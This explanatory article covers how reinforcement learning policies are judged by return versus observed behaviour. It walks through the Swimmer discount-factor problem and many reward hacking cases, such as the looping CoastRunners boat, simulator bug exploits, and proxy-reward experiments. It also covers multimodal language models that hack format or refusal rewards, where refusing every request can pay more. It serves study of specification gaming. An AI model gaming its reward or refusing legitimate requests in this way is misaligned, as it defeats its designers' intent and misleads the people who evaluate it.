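# Checking what a reinforcement learning policy does: observed behaviour alongside return

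## What do return, rollouts and demonstrations tell us about a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward that grades the result, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Engineers use it to control robots, play games such as Go, and train language models that operate software. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, for choosing an action in each situation.

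People mostly judge a policy by its return, the total reward it collects. Return is easy to compute and compare. But a policy can collect plenty of reward in a way that nobody wanted, so researchers also record and watch what it does.

### The basic terms

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes how the two interact. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, which describes the present situation, and selects an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is always a single number. For a robot arm that picks up and places objects, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, the action a voltage for each motor, and the reward +1 for each object placed. For a language model working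 at a computer, the state is roughly the text and screenshots so far, and the action is the next message, click or command.

An *episode* is one attempt with a definite end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. A *policy*, written π, gives each possible action a probability in each state. It can put all the probability on one action, or it can choose partly at random, in which case two runs from the same starting point can look different.

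A *rollout* is the record of the states, actions and rewards in one run, in order. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for its training software, notes that people use the word for both running the policy and the resulting record. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, treats "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout" as near synonyms. A rollout of a simulated robot often comes with a video, and a rollout of a language-model agent often comes with a text log.

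For an episode of n steps with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the undiscounted return is the plain sum:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + rₙ

The discounted return gives later rewards less weight. It uses a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

Gγ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the sixth step counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a smaller γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards. Discounting can also keep the return finite when a task never ends. A robot that earns +1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, but its discounted return is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

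OpenAI notes that practitioners often set up an algorithm to maximise the undiscounted return but use a discount factor in its estimates. Anyone comparing two published returns should check that both are the same kind.

Because the policy and the environment can both involve chance, training aims to raise the *expected return*, J(π), which is the average return over every rollout the policy could produce, weighted by each rollout's probability. A rollout's probability is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the recorded action and the probability that the environment then moves to the recorded next state. Outside toy problems there are too many possible rollouts to sum over, so researchers estimate the expected return by running the policy a number of times and averaging the returns.

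### Why the same return can come from different behaviour

You can't interpret a return without knowing the reward behind it. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that must keep a pole balanced upright. One designer might give a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up. Another might give −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise, and discount future rewards. If the pole falls after 100 steps, the same behaviour has a return of 100 under the first scheme and about −0.37 under the second, with γ = 0.99 and counting only that one fall.

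The opposite case, where different behaviour earns the same return, causes more trouble. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The reader has to explain why the robot doesn't improve. Every escape returns 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster. The usual fix is to give a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.

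That repair only deals with speed. Suppose a robot crosses a garden laid out as a grid, and its goal is three squares east and three squares north. It gets +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, including the last. The shortest route takes six steps, so its return is 10 − 6 = 4. Now put a flower bed on the square one east and one north of the start. The designer never thought about it, so the reward does not include it. One robot goes three squares east and then three north, which avoids the flowers. Another alternates between north and east and walks over them, but it also takes six steps, so both robots get a return of 4.

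Discounting does not distinguish the two robots. Each collects −1 five times and then +9, so with γ = 0.9 both have a discounted return of about 1.22. Any other formula that takes only the rewards as input would also give them the same value. Of the 20 six-step routes to this goal, 12 cross the bed, so the trampling robot's route is not unusual.

The problem gets worse if a fence forces the careful robot to take eight steps. Its return drops to 2, and training for a higher return now pushes the policy towards trampling the flowers. A penalty of 5 for stepping on the bed would fix this by lowering the trampling route's return to −1, but the designer would have to think of the flower bed in advance.

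Rewards leave things out sometimes because the designer was careless, but also, more fundamentally, because good reward design leaves the agent to work out how to reach the goal. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved and to leave the "how" to the agent. In chess, for example, they recommend rewarding only the win, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game. Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning depends on this advice. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a two-legged robot that earns reward for forward speed and learns to balance and walk, although no one wrote down what balance or walking is. However, the return then carries little information about how the robot reached its goal.

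The same paper makes this precise by defining a *behaviour measure* as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, with a larger number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Expected return J is one such measure. For the garden robot, another could be the probability that the policy steps onto the flowers, averaged over the squares next to the bed. As training raises J, the flower measure can rise, fall or stay the same, and you can't tell which from a plot of J.

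A policy's behaviour can also change while its reward hardly moves, so someone who looks only at the reward curve might conclude that the policy has stopped changing. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a language model's training run in which the reward stayed between about 0.47 and 0.51. During the run, the model's conversations grew longer, and the text it spent on thinking before it acted went from 30.3 tokens (word fragments) per rollout before training to 65.4 after.

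### Two meanings of "demonstration"

In this field the word "demonstration" has two senses, and mixing them up leads to real confusion about what a piece of evidence supports.

A *policy demonstration* is a rollout, or a clip from one, shown to let people see what the learned policy does. Rachum and colleagues use "demonstration" this way in describing ASQ-IT, a tool that lets a user specify a situation on a simulated highway, such as a car starting behind another in one lane and ending in a different lane. The tool searches stored rollouts for matches and plays them back.

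A *reference demonstration* is a recording of a person or a trusted controller doing the task as intended. *Learning to Present* (2026), on training a language model to make slides, calls such recordings "expert trajectories" and uses 48 of them in its larger training run. A reference demonstration is evidence about the task, but by itself it isn't evidence about the policy, even if the policy learned from it. For example, a video of a gardener walking around the flower bed shows what the owner wants, but the robot may still walk over the flowers.

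The best-known recommendation to publish recordings comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, in which Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) urged researchers to present "not only returns but demonstrations of the learned policy in action". The paper, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2018, examines why researchers who rerun a published method often get different results. The team trained four algorithms on simulated bodies that hop, run, walk and swim, and varied the network design, the random seed and the implementation.

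The sentence appears in the middle of the paper, in the results on how the choice of environment affects a comparison. It follows the example of a simulated swimmer that could earn a respectable return by curling up and flailing, with a footnote linking to the video. The closing recommendations cover settings, seeds, significance tests and full reporting, but not recordings. The well-known sentence is therefore a remark supported by one good example. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether watching recordings improves anyone's judgement, and they gave no procedure for choosing clips or deciding how many to show.

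They worried that readers of research papers might take a learning curve that rises and levels off as a sign of success, and credit an algorithm with a task it never learned. Each entry in the paper's own tables reduces 500 rollouts, the last 100 from each of five training runs, to an average return and an error margin.

### Three questions about a policy

Someone checking a policy may want to know whether it scores well, whether it does the task as intended, or whether it will keep doing so in new situations. Good evidence on one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

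Given enough runs, return directly measures how well a policy scores. Rollouts supply the rewards that are added up to get the return, but otherwise add little here. For some tasks, the score is almost all that matters. A chess program that earns +1 only for winning, and wins, has done what its designer asked.

*Does it do the task as intended?* Answering this requires a standard other than the reward, and engineers call that standard a specification. In a survey of safety testing, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification, and DeepMind (2019) describes a bug as behaviour inconsistent with a system's intended functionality. But "specification" can mean what the designer wants or what the designer managed to write down. DeepMind researchers call the first the ideal specification and the second the design specification, according to Analytics India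 Magazine. The reward belongs with the design specification, which the trampling robot satisfies perfectly without doing what the designer wants.

Rollouts record a policy's actions, so a person can compare them with a purpose that the reward leaves out. The robot's path, for example, shows whether it went through the flowers. Rollouts also show how a policy fails, which a low score does not. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, argues that single-number rewards hide odd behaviour, and describes a system for analysing whole rollouts. In failed runs, the agents often repeated the same kind of tool call until they ran out of room for text, when they could have asked for the missing information.

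A policy's training score can rise much more than its success at the task. *SeekJudge* (2026) measures this gap in agents that operate a computer. Each training rollout received two verdicts, one from the AI model that supplied the reward and one from the rule-based check of OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. With one reward model, CUAJudge, the share of rollouts that passed the reward model's own test rose by 30.1 percentage points over 75 training steps, while the share that passed the rule-based check rose by 5.1. With SeekJudge, the reward model that the paper proposes, the gains were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The CUAJudge run therefore improved more than twice as much by the training score, but only about half as much by the rule-based check. The rules are also just one attempt to define what counts as finishing a task, so even 9.5 points may not be the true gain.

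Some researchers now report task success and observed behaviour separately. *RDA* (2026), which presents an automated system for designing rewards, reports both a success rate and an "alignment rate", a score for how faithfully the policy's behaviour in videos matches the written instruction.

A single rollout can still mislead, because some behaviours are patterns across many rollouts. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that answers 10% of all requests with the same pop song. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so the fault is visible only across many requests.

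*Will it do so in new situations?* Neither return nor rollouts show this directly, because both describe only the states the policy visited during the test. The careful garden robot passes only one of the four squares that border the flower bed, so its rollout doesn't show what the policy would do from the other three. A tester could start the robot on those squares and watch, but this would give evidence only about those squares in that garden. Two policies with matching rollouts may also work differently inside. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) reports policies that visit the same states and select the same actions while relying on different features of their observations. Such policies could act differently once those features stop occurring together.

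## Why did returns on the Swimmer benchmark mislead researchers?

The curled-up, flailing policy that Henderson and colleagues described was trained on Swimmer, a standard test for reinforcement learning algorithms. Researchers published low Swimmer scores for years before anyone fully explained what was going wrong. The case shows how a return can mislead, and how much of the explanation researchers can find by watching a policy.

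### The swimmer and its reward

The swimmer is a simulated creature made of three straight sticks joined end to end by two hinges. It lies in a flat pool of thick fluid. At each step, the policy chooses a twisting force between −1 and 1 for each hinge. The goal is to move to the right as fast as possible, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

The exact reward appears in the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer*, the reference page for the benchmark's software:

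reward = (change in horizontal position) / 0.04 − 0.0001 × (a₁² + a₂²)

A step lasts 0.04 seconds, so the first term is the forward speed during that step. The second term is a penalty for effort, where a₁ and a₂ are the two twisting forces. The penalty totals at most 0.2 over an episode, so we can ignore it.

When you add up the first term over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, and the undiscounted return is 25 times the distance travelled. A return of 350 means 14 metres, and a return of 130 means 5.2 metres. Swimmer's reward therefore includes what the designer wanted, unlike the garden robot's, which left out the flowers. A policy can't get a high undiscounted return on Swimmer without travelling far.

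The distance depends on which part of the body you measure. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) says the benchmark uses the speed of the neck, or front hinge, because this is simpler to calculate than the speed of the centre of mass. The Farama page calls the measured point the "front tip". The choice matters because the swimmer can throw its neck forward once without swimming anywhere.

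### A respectable score without swimming

Henderson and colleagues report a return of about 130 for the flailing policy. In the table, that figure appears among the average returns of the four algorithms they tested. The ranges are 95% confidence bounds, which show how uncertain each average is.

| Policy or algorithm | Return on Swimmer | 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | 214 | 141 to 287 |
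| *The policy that curls up and flails* | *about 130* | *not given* |
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | 107 | 101 to 118 |
| Actor Critic using Kronecker-Factored Trust Region (ACKTR) | 50 | 42 to 55 |
| Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) | 31 | 21 to 46 |

The policy that flailed instead of swimming would have ranked above three of the four algorithms. Even the upper bound for PPO is below 130. The paper doesn't identify which algorithm produced this policy.

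TRPO's return of 214 is also hard to interpret, because it averages five training runs that can turn out very differently. As a hypothetical example, if three runs flailed and scored 130 each, and two swam and scored 340 each, the average would be 214. A reader who saw only that average might think all five runs had learned to swim moderately well.

You need to know what a good swimmer scores to interpret any of these numbers. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) reached 366 with a very simple policy, in which each force is a weighted sum of the observations. They compared this with a score of 131, taken from the OpenAI Gym website, for a neural network trained with TRPO. The flailing policy scores almost exactly the same as that network. They also set a threshold of 325 for success on Swimmer and "visually verified" that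 policies with such scores were proficient at the task. This is a good use of recordings because it links a score to behaviour that someone has seen.

Without that check, a low score can be mistaken for a success. *Improved Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) reports that its algorithm beat the alternatives on a later version of Swimmer, but its best score of about 109 is less than the flailing policy earned on the earlier version. The policy may still have been swimming, since a slow but proper stroke could earn the same score, and a recording would show whether it was.

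### Why training favoured the wrong movement

*CEM-RL* (2018), by Pourchot and Sigaud, compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method, which tries many policies, keeps the best and makes new ones similar to them. On Swimmer, the evolutionary method did better alone than when combined with reinforcement learning. The paper remarks that being better at reinforcement learning seemed to make an algorithm worse at Swimmer. It proposed that the cause was a "deceptive gradient", meaning that the learning signal pushed the policy in a bad direction. This described the problem well but didn't explain where the bad signal came from.

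Sigaud also co-wrote the fuller diagnosis that Franceschetti and colleagues published in 2022. They looked at the best behaviour that different methods had found, picked out three representative movements, and plotted the speed of the neck at every step.

One movement was a snake-like wave, which kept the swimmer going for the whole episode. The other two began with a burst faster than the wave's top speed, then slowed sharply. In one of these, the body folded into a U shape and could no longer propel itself, so it soon stopped.

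The snake-like movement travels furthest, but training can favour other movements. Franceschetti and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor. Researchers report the undiscounted return, but the algorithms usually train on a discounted one, often with γ = 0.99. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004, a reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode has almost no weight, while the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total. A policy that moves quickly at the start can therefore get a higher discounted return than one that swims steadily.

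An invented example shows how the ranking flips. Suppose a steady swimmer earns 0.35 at every step. A lunger earns 2 per step for 20 steps, and then gets stuck and earns nothing. The discounted return of a constant reward r over n steps is

r × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the steady swimmer's discounted return is 0.35 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / 0.01, or about 35.0, and the lunger's is 2 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / 0.01, or about 36.4.

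| Discount factor | Steady swimmer | Lunger |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 1) | 350 | 40 |
| 0.9999 | about 333 | about 40 |
| 0.99 | about 35.0 | about 36.4 |

The lunger covers about a ninth of the distance but has the higher discounted return at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. With these made-up speeds, the two returns are equal at about γ = 0.9904, so a small increase in γ reverses the ranking. Franceschetti and colleagues made the same comparison with measured speeds. At γ = 0.99, throwing the tail forward and getting stuck had a higher discounted return than the snake-like movement, but at γ = 0.99999 the ranking was reversed.

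They conclude that the algorithms had found the best behaviour for the objective they were given, which goes a little further than the evidence. The comparison shows that lunging beats swimming at γ = 0.99, but a policy that lunged and then swam would beat both, earning about 65 in the invented example. Perhaps the creature can't recover from the lunge quickly enough to do this, or perhaps the algorithms got stuck before they found out how. Henderson and colleagues favoured the second kind of explanation. They called the flailing a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes only make worse, although a very different policy would do better. Both explanations could be partly right.

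### Two ways to fix it

The simplest fix is to raise the discount factor. With γ = 0.9999, Franceschetti and colleagues got returns above 300 from four standard algorithms (TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC), though two were somewhat unstable during training.

Later results in *RVI-SAC* (2024) support these findings. The paper tested SAC at several values of the discount factor γ, which makes it easier to isolate its effect. SAC needed a γ of 0.999 on Swimmer, but 0.99 was the best value tried on the other tasks. The paper's method, which trains on the average reward per step without a discount factor, matched SAC's Swimmer result at 0.999.

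The finding about the other tasks also explains why so many people used 0.99. Rewards far in the future are hard to estimate, so giving them less weight makes training steadier. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) pointed out that practitioners tend to treat the discount factor as a setting to tune, although it is formally part of the task. They called the discounted return a "proxy objective" and proposed a training method that avoids it, which they tested on Swimmer and other tasks. The proxy does little harm on most benchmarks, but on Swimmer the usual discount factor changed which movement was best.

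The other fix is to move the speed sensor from the neck to the head. Throwing the tail forward then has little effect on the measured speed, so the lunge no longer earns much reward. Franceschetti and colleagues credit this fix to a 2019 paper. Unlike raising γ, which changes only the training, moving the sensor changes the benchmark, so scores on the modified swimmer aren't comparable with scores on the original.

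### What happens to the earlier results?

Franceschetti and colleagues list nine papers that compared or combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary and similar methods on Swimmer, and three more that used reinforcement learning alone. They argue that readers should disregard the reinforcement learning results on Swimmer in these papers. The list includes *CEM-RL*, earlier work by their co-author Sigaud.

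The scores may be accurate, but they compare methods trained on different objectives. Evolutionary methods evaluate each policy by its total return over the episode, which is also the number that researchers publish. Researchers trained the reinforcement learning algorithms on a discounted return but scored them on the undiscounted one. A table in which evolution scores 300 and reinforcement learning scores 100 may therefore be very weak evidence about which kind of method is better at learning to swim.

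They overgeneralise from the literature when they write that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, barely reaches 100 on Swimmer. Poor scores were common, but TRPO averaged 214 in the table above.

### Why do the two papers give different returns?

Henderson and colleagues report a return of about 130 for the flailing policy. Franceschetti and colleagues say that training often gets stuck at around 40, and elsewhere mention methods that level off below 120. Neither paper explains the difference.

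Returns on Swimmer most likely misled researchers because the researchers were watching different movements. A return of 40 means the neck advanced 1.6 metres, which fits a single lunge followed by a stall. A return of 130 means it advanced 5.2 metres, so the swimmer must have kept moving forward for longer, which fits a body that curls up and continues to flail.

The supplement to Henderson and colleagues' paper also gives a different discount factor, γ = 0.995, for all four algorithms. At that value, a reward loses half its weight after about 138 steps, compared with 69 at 0.99. Training would therefore have more strongly favoured a movement that kept earning reward after the first burst. In the invented example, the steady swimmer has the higher discounted return at 0.995, about 69.5 compared with 38.2. So the calculation for γ = 0.99 doesn't fully account for the flailing policy, and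 the local optimum may have mattered more in the paper's experiments.

The two groups also used different versions of the benchmark. Henderson and colleagues used version 1, while the 2022 paper mostly concerns versions 2 and 3. The Farama Foundation lists a new interface to the physics simulator in version 2 but no change to the reward, so the version difference seems a less likely cause. Someone could check by training the same algorithm on version 1 and a later version at both discount factors.

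### Seeing a fault and finding its cause

Anyone watching the video that Henderson and colleagues published could see that the policy wasn't swimming, even without knowing anything about discount factors.

But nobody could identify the cause from the video. A badly designed reward, too little training, a faulty learning algorithm or an unsuitable discount factor could each make a creature curl up and flail in the same way. Someone who blamed the reward might have spent weeks rewriting it, when changing one training setting would have helped.

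Finding the cause took three more steps. Plots of speed over time showed that the poor movements earned most of their reward at the start. The discounted sums then showed that training at γ = 0.99 would favour such a movement over swimming. Finally, training with a higher γ produced scores above 300. This last result is the most convincing, because if the algorithms had still scored 40 with γ = 0.9999, the discount factor would not have been the cause.

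## In what other ways can a high return hide unwanted behaviour?

On Swimmer, the reward measured what the designers wanted, and the discount factor caused much of the problem. In other cases, the problem is in the reward itself or in the simulator that computes it.

What a designer wants is often hard to measure, so they use a *proxy reward*, which rewards something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. A policy is *reward hacking* when it earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose.

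### Rewarding a by-product of the task

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. The player is meant to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but earns points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained with those points as its reward. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean good racing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

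The policy drove the boat in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players. A few seconds of video are enough to see that the policy wasn't racing, but someone who compared only the scores would conclude that it raced better than people do.

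Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the targets as a case of *reward shaping*, which means giving rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. They note that shaping can change which policy is best unless the bonuses are "potential-based". To make a potential-based bonus, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. A move from s to s′ then earns

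γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the bonuses along a path add up to the final Φ minus the starting Φ, because the intermediate terms cancel. A boat that circles back to its starting point therefore gets a total bonus of zero. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners did not cancel in this way, so every lap added points.

A second example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another within 7.5 seconds. Their default reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but they also designed shaping rewards to speed up learning. Krakovna and colleagues describe a policy from this work that was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick. The designers wanted the arm to stack the red brick on the blue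 one, but the policy turned the red brick upside down instead.

If the bricks are the same size, the red brick's bottom face is about one brick above the table both when it sits on the blue brick and when it lies upside down on the table. Flipping therefore earned about as much as stacking, and it was much easier. Krakovna and colleagues give no score for the policy. A high score would not have distinguished the two behaviours, but their animation shows the difference immediately.

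They suggest two more conditions, both of which an upside-down brick fails: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. They also warn that a condition like this is easy to miss when writing a reward.

### Rewarding survival

Hopper is a simulated one-legged body that should hop forward as fast as it can. It earns reward for forward speed, plus a bonus of 1 for every step until it falls or the episode ends after 1,000 steps. A hopper that stands still for the whole episode therefore gets a return of 1,000, minus a small penalty for effort.

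Suppose a policy that is just learning to hop earns another 1 per step for speed but falls after 40 steps. Its return is 40 × 2 = 80. This policy is closer to what the designer wants, but standing still scores far more. Standing still also has the higher discounted return, about 100 to 66 at γ = 0.99. Training can therefore settle on standing before the policy learns to hop.

Henderson and colleagues report that DDPG, one of their four algorithms, did this on Hopper. Its average return was 1,632, with 95% bounds of 607 to 2,370. The bonus accounts for at most 1,000 of that, so at least one of the five training runs must also have moved forward. TRPO averaged 2,965 on the same task, so hopping properly earns far more than standing. Unlike the boat's reward, which favoured the wrong behaviour, the hopper's reward favoured the right one, but training with DDPG failed to reach it.

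The bonus for staying up is larger on Humanoid, a simulated human body that should run forward. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that it is 5 per step, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps gets a return of almost 5,000, and one that then falls forward at the very end gets more than 5,000.

Researchers often compare algorithms by how many episodes they need to reach a threshold return. Earlier papers used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 on Humanoid. A humanoid can reach 2,500 by standing for just over half an episode, and standing for a full episode earns about 95% of 5,280. Mania and colleagues argue that neither threshold is a meaningful test of locomotion, and used 6,000 instead.

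Their own method makes random changes to a simple policy and moves towards the changes that earn more. With the bonus in place, it produced policies that stood still for a thousand steps. They then removed the bonus during training but kept it when scoring the finished policies, and their best humanoid policies averaged a return of more than 11,500.

A humanoid can learn to move without running. When Mania and colleagues trained policies with 100 random seeds, some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits came from seeds on which training was slower, and the paper doesn't report their returns separately. The reward depends on forward speed, not on which way the body faces or how many legs it uses, so the return doesn't directly show the gait. Most papers at the time used fewer than ten seeds, so researchers could easily have missed gaits like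 these.

### Exploiting errors in the simulator

A policy can also earn reward through a mistake in the simulator. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a case in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. The policies were rewarded for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Under this reward, larger networks generally steered better and scored higher in the game.

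Some policies found a bug that stops the plane at the beginning of the level. The game kept running, so these policies collected a high reward for surviving without shooting. A recording would show that the plane never moves. The game score would also reveal the problem, because a stationary plane passes no checkpoints.

*Back to Basics* (2018), which tested an evolutionary method on Atari games, reports a policy that found a bug in Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and earns points for changing their colours. After five hours of training, the policy had an average score of 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Two other Qbert results for the same method and training time were about 16,700 and 5,100.

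The policy failed to exploit the bug in 22 of 30 test runs, and its scores in those runs were low. If the average covers all 30 runs, the other eight must have scored nearly a million points each. The average is therefore not typical of either kind of run, and someone who watched one run at random would have had a 73% chance of missing the exploit.

Physics simulators have subtler errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes Karl Sims's attempt to evolve swimming creatures. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. This worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to exploit the method's errors.

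A weight bouncing on a spring shows how such an error can create energy. Let ω be how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second, and Δt the length of a simulation step in seconds. Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

Over 100 steps, the energy grows by about 1% for a slow movement with ωΔt = 0.01, which nobody would notice, but by about 170% for a fast movement with ωΔt = 0.1. A creature that twitches quickly could therefore gain energy from simulation error, even though the simulator looks accurate for ordinary swimming.

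Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases matter outside simulators too, because they stem from false assumptions about how the environment works, and designers also make such assumptions about the real world. They imagine a system that optimises traffic and exploits a security flaw in the routing software that the designers never considered.

### Leaving out a cost

The garden robot trampled the flowers because its reward didn't include them. Pan and colleagues give a medical example, in which a policy decided every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its reward was based on a measure of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

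Larger networks reduced this risk further but used more insulin. The paper put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At these prices, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment was more expensive overall, so a patient who struggles to pay for insulin could be worse off under the policy with the better score.

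Watching this policy would not have been enough to find the problem. A log of the doses would have shown that it used more insulin, but someone still had to look up the prices and calculate the cost.

In the same paper, Pan and colleagues trained policies to set social distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. The reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure because the public may resist restrictions when few people seem to be ill, though a public health official might call it good policy.

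### Measuring the gap

Individual cases show that a policy can earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended, but they don't show how often this happens. In an early attempt to study this systematically, Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards across four environments, trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the policies with a separate "true" reward. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks got larger. In four of those five, it fell suddenly as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

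One of the sudden changes happened in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp.

Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and another is stopped on the ramp, waiting to join. If it stays there, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. If it merges and everyone slows to 27, the average is 27. The proxy is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, although its passengers never reach their destination.

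The team also checked whether hacking happened only when the proxy was a poor guide to the true reward. They ran each policy 30 times and measured the correlation between proxy and true reward. It was usually positive, even in settings where hacking occurred. The correlation describes a policy's behaviour at the time of measurement, and further training can change that behaviour so that the correlation no longer holds.

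The proxy reward did not always rise when the true reward fell. When the researchers let the cars control their acceleration more precisely, the true reward dropped but the proxy reward stayed about the same, so nobody could have noticed the drop from the proxy's return alone. These experiments are from 2022, and the researchers also chose the formulas for the true rewards, which may leave things out too.

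Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that also take images as input in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, a small model answered questions about charts and earned reward only for the format of its answers. Training produced a 4.7-fold gain in reward but only a 1.1-fold gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.172 per unit of extra reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that also depended on the answer's correctness.

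Their main experiments used questions about images, some of them harmful. The model was supposed to answer the harmless questions and refuse the harmful ones. The simplest reward, called "outcome-only", mostly depended on whether the model refused:

| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |

If a question has probability p of being harmful, the average reward for refusing is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5, and the average reward for answering is the negative of this. A model that can't distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones therefore gets more reward by refusing whenever p is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 234 of 649 questions (36%) were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have received more reward than one that answered everything, ignoring small adjustments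 for length and repetition.

Yao and colleagues then used a much larger AI model to judge how often the trained models' responses showed reward hacking. They compared the outcome-only reward with an "answer-aware" reward, which also checked the response's words against a reference answer. An "evidence-aware" reward also gave points for naming things in the image and took points off for unsupported words.

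| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found. Checking the answer also reduced hacking, but adding the evidence check increased it slightly at every size, probably because a model could earn the points by listing objects without using them to answer the question.

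An average improvement can hide many responses that got worse. After reinforcement learning with the answer-aware reward, the largest model's responses were slightly better on average, but 26.4% were worse than before. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% were worse.

The paper claims that reinforcement learning creates new failures. Its main evidence is that hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen during training. This shows that the extra reward went disproportionately to hacking, but the earlier responses to the same questions might also have been bad, so the failures may not be new. The share of responses that got worse is better evidence of new failures. The trained models and the judge all came from the Qwen3-VL family, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models or to human judges.

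### Is a surprising strategy a hack or a discovery?

Some surprising strategies are what a designer hopes for. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks. *Back to Basics* describes a policy that made a hole at one side and sent the ball through it, which earned many points quickly and looks like good play. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They place such strategies on a spectrum with hacks like the flipped brick, and say there is no objective way to separate the two.

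A practical test is whether the designer, after seeing the behaviour, would keep the reward unchanged. The designer of a Breakout or Go program would, but the designer of the stacking task would change it, as would anyone who wanted the boat to race. The simulator has to count as part of the reward for this test, because someone who saw the stationary plane in Riverraid might fix the bug and leave the reward formula alone.

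The standing hopper is a borderline case. A designer could reasonably keep using its reward to score policies, since hopping properly earns about three times as much as standing still. Standing still is then a failure to learn the task rather than a hack, and the remedy is to change the training. Mania and colleagues did roughly this with the humanoid when they removed the bonus during training only.

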